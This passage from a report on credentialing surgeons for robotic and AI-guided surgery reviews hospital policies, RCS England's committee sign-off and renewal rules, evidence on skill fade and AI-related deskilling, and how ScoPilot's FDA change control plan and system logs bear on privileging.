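The Institute for Surgical Excellence (ISE) has tried to make hospitals' requirements more consistent. ISE's *Robotic Surgery Credentialing Initiative* lists four publications from the project. One of them, published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2020, reviewed the robotic surgery policies of 42 American hospitals.

Most of these hospitals used a set number of proctored operations as a proxy for proficiency. The number averaged 3.24 and ranged from one to ten. Thirty-four policies (81%) included requirements for keeping permission to operate, which averaged about seven robotic operations a year and ranged from one to 15. Only 11 policies (26%) limited the time between operations.

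The reviewers concluded that the policies were probably inadequate to ensure proficiency, because few described continuing checks of surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes. This is a fair criticism of what the hospitals measured, but the review did not compare complication rates under strict and lenient policies, so it can't show how much harm the lenient ones caused. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery (2024)* notes that nobody has data linking credentialing to surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes.

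The renewal requirements also look low compared with some professional advice. According to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, the Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons recommends 20 to 24 operations a year, about three times the average in the hospital policies. But higher minimums limit how many surgeons can share a robot. Harris and colleagues estimate that a robot used for a typical working week could handle 375 operations a year, enough for 18 surgeons who each need 20 operations but only seven who each need 50. A strict minimum could mean fewer and busier robotic surgeons, which may be good for patients but unpopular with the departments that lose access.

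### What the experts recommend

ISE's project also produced expert recommendations. The organisers invited 28 robotic surgery experts to a conference, then asked them to vote on 91 proposed criteria in three rounds. Seventy-six criteria reached the required 80% agreement. The experts wanted hospitals to base permission to operate on video review and clearly defined performance benchmarks, and to keep monitoring outcomes afterwards.

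This is a better basis than counting operations, despite the problems with video scores and pass marks described earlier. Agreement among experts doesn't show that the criteria prevent injuries. ISE's conferences included hospitals, surgical societies, government agencies and industry, which has a financial interest in how hard it is to qualify.

At the American College of Surgeons session in October 2025, Coker explained why hospitals may adopt such rules slowly. Leaders at Johns Hopkins rejected the first robotic credentialing policy because they wanted to avoid bureaucracy and leave the decision to departments. They changed their minds a few years later, when the hospital's malpractice insurer refused to cover robotic operations without a policy. Lawyers for injured patients had begun asking about surgeons' training and privileges. An insurer can evidently get a hospital to adopt a policy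 when a professional recommendation can't, though the insurer may be satisfied with one that is easy to defend in court and does little for patients.

Another speaker, Thomas Varghese of the University of Utah, said surgeons were more likely to have lasting success with a robot if they did more than three proctored operations and more than 20 operations in their first 90 days. They also did better if they brought a member of their team to the training. Intuitive included these points in a training curriculum. The advice is sensible, but "success" seems to mean that the surgeon kept using the robot. Surgeons who operate that often may also have been more committed, or had more suitable patients, from the start.

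Professional societies are still working on firmer standards. In 2025 a SAGES group was preparing a review of which criteria have evidence behind them. The gynaecological society AAGL, whose last guidance dates from 2014, is recruiting experts for a new guideline, according to its *CALL FOR EXPERTS*.

### Committee sign-off in England

RCS England recommends that every hospital with a surgical robot have an oversight committee, with members from the surgical departments that use it, the operating theatre staff, and the people responsible for audit and governance. The surgeon, the proctor and either the scrub nurse or the anaesthetist sign a form for each proctored operation. The committee uses these forms and the proctor's letter to decide whether the surgeon may operate independently. The third signature is a useful safeguard because a nurse may have noticed problems at the bedside that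 neither surgeon saw.

The permission should apply to one type of robot where appropriate, and only to procedures agreed with the proctor. The committee should review the surgeon's results again before allowing them to continue beyond the first 20 operations. But RCS England acknowledges that there is "no validated accreditation system" for robotic surgery. Each committee therefore makes a local judgement, and one hospital could approve a surgeon whom another has turned down.

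RCS England also gives example rules for renewal. The numbers in them have changed since the 2023 version, which Burke and colleagues summarise.

| Rule | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial simulator or laboratory training | 9 hours | 30 hours |
| Simulator exercises every two years, with a score of 90% | 5 | 10 |
| Absence that triggers a check | More than 90 days | More than 60 days |
| Operations that exempt a surgeon from the renewal rules | More than 50 in two years | More than 50 a year |

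The 2025 rules are stricter on every point but, like the college's training minimums, they are only indicative. Surgeons who are not exempt must also show at least 20 high-complexity operations a year. If they miss a requirement, a proctor oversees their next two operations.

The exemption makes sense for hand skills, because a surgeon who operates every week gets plenty of practice. It makes less sense for supervising an automatic camera, because the busiest surgeons have seen the camera work correctly most often and may be the most inclined to stop checking it. A hospital that adopts these rules for an AI-guided system should keep the takeover test for everyone.

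### Time away from the robot

Surgeons' robotic skills can fade quickly. Jenison and colleagues reported in 2012 that newly trained surgeons performed significantly worse after about four weeks without practice. Experienced surgeons may well keep their skills longer, so this is weak evidence for any particular limit, but it does suggest that a minimum number of operations is not enough by itself. On average, the American policies require seven operations a year. A surgeon could meet that requirement by operating about once every seven weeks, or by doing all seven operations in January.

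Green and colleagues cite a recommended maximum break of four months, twice as long as RCS England's. After a longer break, they suggest a planned return with a proctor or at least oversight by another robotic surgeon. RCS England lets the surgeon choose between simulator exercises and an observed operation. For an AI-guided camera, the simulator is probably the better choice because the instructor can make the tracking fail. Hospitals should also count the break from the surgeon's last use of instrument following, since someone who has operated every week with the mode switched off is still out of practice at supervising it.

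### Time away from unaided work

These rules measure how long a surgeon has gone without using the robot, but a surgeon can also go too long without working unaided. The main clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

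The result is worrying because the 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, and something other than AI could have changed between the two periods. For example, the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive when it was off, rather than less able to recognise an adenoma. Better concentration might correct inattention fairly quickly, while a loss of skill would need retraining.

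The result is most relevant to image guidance, where the surgeon also searches an image with the software's help. It is weaker evidence about robotic cameras, because following an instrument is a different skill from finding a growth. The Leipzig experiment on manual skill was too brief to provide stronger evidence.

Even before it is known whether relying on AI weakens skills, hospitals can test for a decline each time they renew permission to operate. A surgeon who routinely uses image guidance could identify the anatomy in a set of videos without it. A team that relies on a robotic camera could do a simulated operation with a person holding the laparoscope. If scores fell from one renewal to the next, the hospital could schedule some routine operations without AI.

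### New procedures and incidents

The more a new procedure differs from what the surgeon already does, the more extra checking it should require. Green and colleagues suggest that a small variation may need no further training, but a surgeon starting to remove part of the pancreas with a robot should repeat the whole process, from observing experts to proctored operations. With an AI-guided camera, an operation the surgeon knows well may still be new to the software. Moving from the gallbladder to the colon, for example, may bring in different instruments and require the camera to cover a larger area.

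The committee should review a serious incident without waiting for the next scheduled renewal. Burke and colleagues recommend that committees meet at least every three months and decide in advance what would trigger an urgent meeting. Green and colleagues suggest a live dashboard that shows warning signs such as blood loss over 500 mL, a switch to open surgery, or an operation that takes more than twice the average time. These signs, like the patient studies of Maestro, would not reveal a brief tracking error that hurt nobody.

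If the camera may have contributed to an injury, the hospital should consider switching off the automatic mode for everyone until it knows the cause. Suspending only the surgeon would leave colleagues exposed to the same software fault. It would also teach them that they can lose their privileges for reporting a problem.

### ScoPilot's change control plan

A software update can change the camera's behaviour overnight, even though nothing about the surgeon has changed. The maker needs a new 510(k) clearance for most significant changes to a cleared device. Under a predetermined change control plan, however, the regulator approves a description of future changes and how the maker will test them, and the maker can then release those changes without applying again.

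The FDA approved such a plan for ScoPilot in June 2025. Under the plan, Moon Surgical may retrain the software on new data to recognise its current instrument types more accurately and across more brands, and may add cautery hooks as a new type. The company must test both changes the same way as before, with equivalent performance requirements. If it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it needs a new clearance.

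Moon Surgical must tell users about an update. They receive a release note and a new manual, and a company employee visits to install the software. The public summary of the plan does not require users to retrain or take a test. The June 2025 application added both the plan and wireless data transfer. Moon Surgical did no usability validation for that application, saying that the modification was "not user-facing" and did not add or change any risks.

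That reasoning is convincing for wireless data transfer and fairly convincing for better recognition of familiar instruments, but less convincing for cautery hooks. Once the software recognises hooks, it could confuse a hook with the instrument the surgeon selected. A hook can also burn tissue, so losing sight of it is more dangerous than losing sight of a grasper. A release note could explain this, but a surgeon who missed the employee's visit might never read it.

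Moon Surgical appears to be using the plan already. In June 2026, the company announced that version 2.7 of Maestro's software improved ScoPilot with data from "newly observed instruments and clinical configurations", and said the plan had made this possible (Moon Surgical, 2026). It was installing the update on robots already in hospitals, subject to regulatory requirements. The company did not specify in the announcement whether ScoPilot could now follow cautery hooks. The automated set-up in the same version is not one of the two changes in the plan, so Moon Surgical would need either a separate clearance for that function or a documented reason for not needing one.

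A company executive said the plan would let Moon Surgical "continuously expand what ScoPilot can do", according to Surgical Robotics Technology's *Moon Surgical Wins FDA Clearance for Maestro™ Connectivity*. Frequent updates would make it impractical to repeat the whole privileging process each time. A hospital could match the check to the change:

- For more brands of a familiar instrument, each surgeon reads and signs a short notice.
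- For a new type of instrument, the surgeon also repeats the simulator test in which the camera follows the wrong tool.
- For a new automatic function, the surgeon needs separate permission to use it.

The hospital should get the release note before the installation visit so that it can decide which check applies and, if possible, keep the new function switched off until surgeons have passed that check.

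### What logs and incident reports could add

Renewal committees mostly see how many operations a surgeon has done and how the patients fared. System logs could also show them when the surgeon last used the automatic mode, for how long, on which software version, and how often the surgeon overrode it. Surgical Robotics Technology reports that Maestro Insights, a cloud service connected to the robot, lets hospitals track how much they use the robot and their progress towards their goals. The report does not mention overrides. A hospital could make access to override data a condition of buying the system.

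A low number of overrides may reflect missed errors rather than skill. Suppose one surgeon overrides the camera twice in 40 operations and another does so 12 times. If reviewers find on video 15 tracking errors in the first surgeon's operations and 13 in the second's, and each override corrected one error, the first surgeon caught 2 of 15 and the second caught 12 of 13. Watching every video would take too long, so reviewers could sample a few operations per surgeon and add any in which the log shows a sudden camera movement.

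Incident reports can include information missing from the log, such as why a surgeon thought the camera was following the other grasper. But someone has to notice a problem to report it, so a surgeon with no reports may be either very safe or not paying attention. Reports are more informative when the hospital combines them across surgeons. If overrides triple for every surgeon in the month after an update, the software is the likely cause, and the hospital should contact the maker before questioning anyone's competence.
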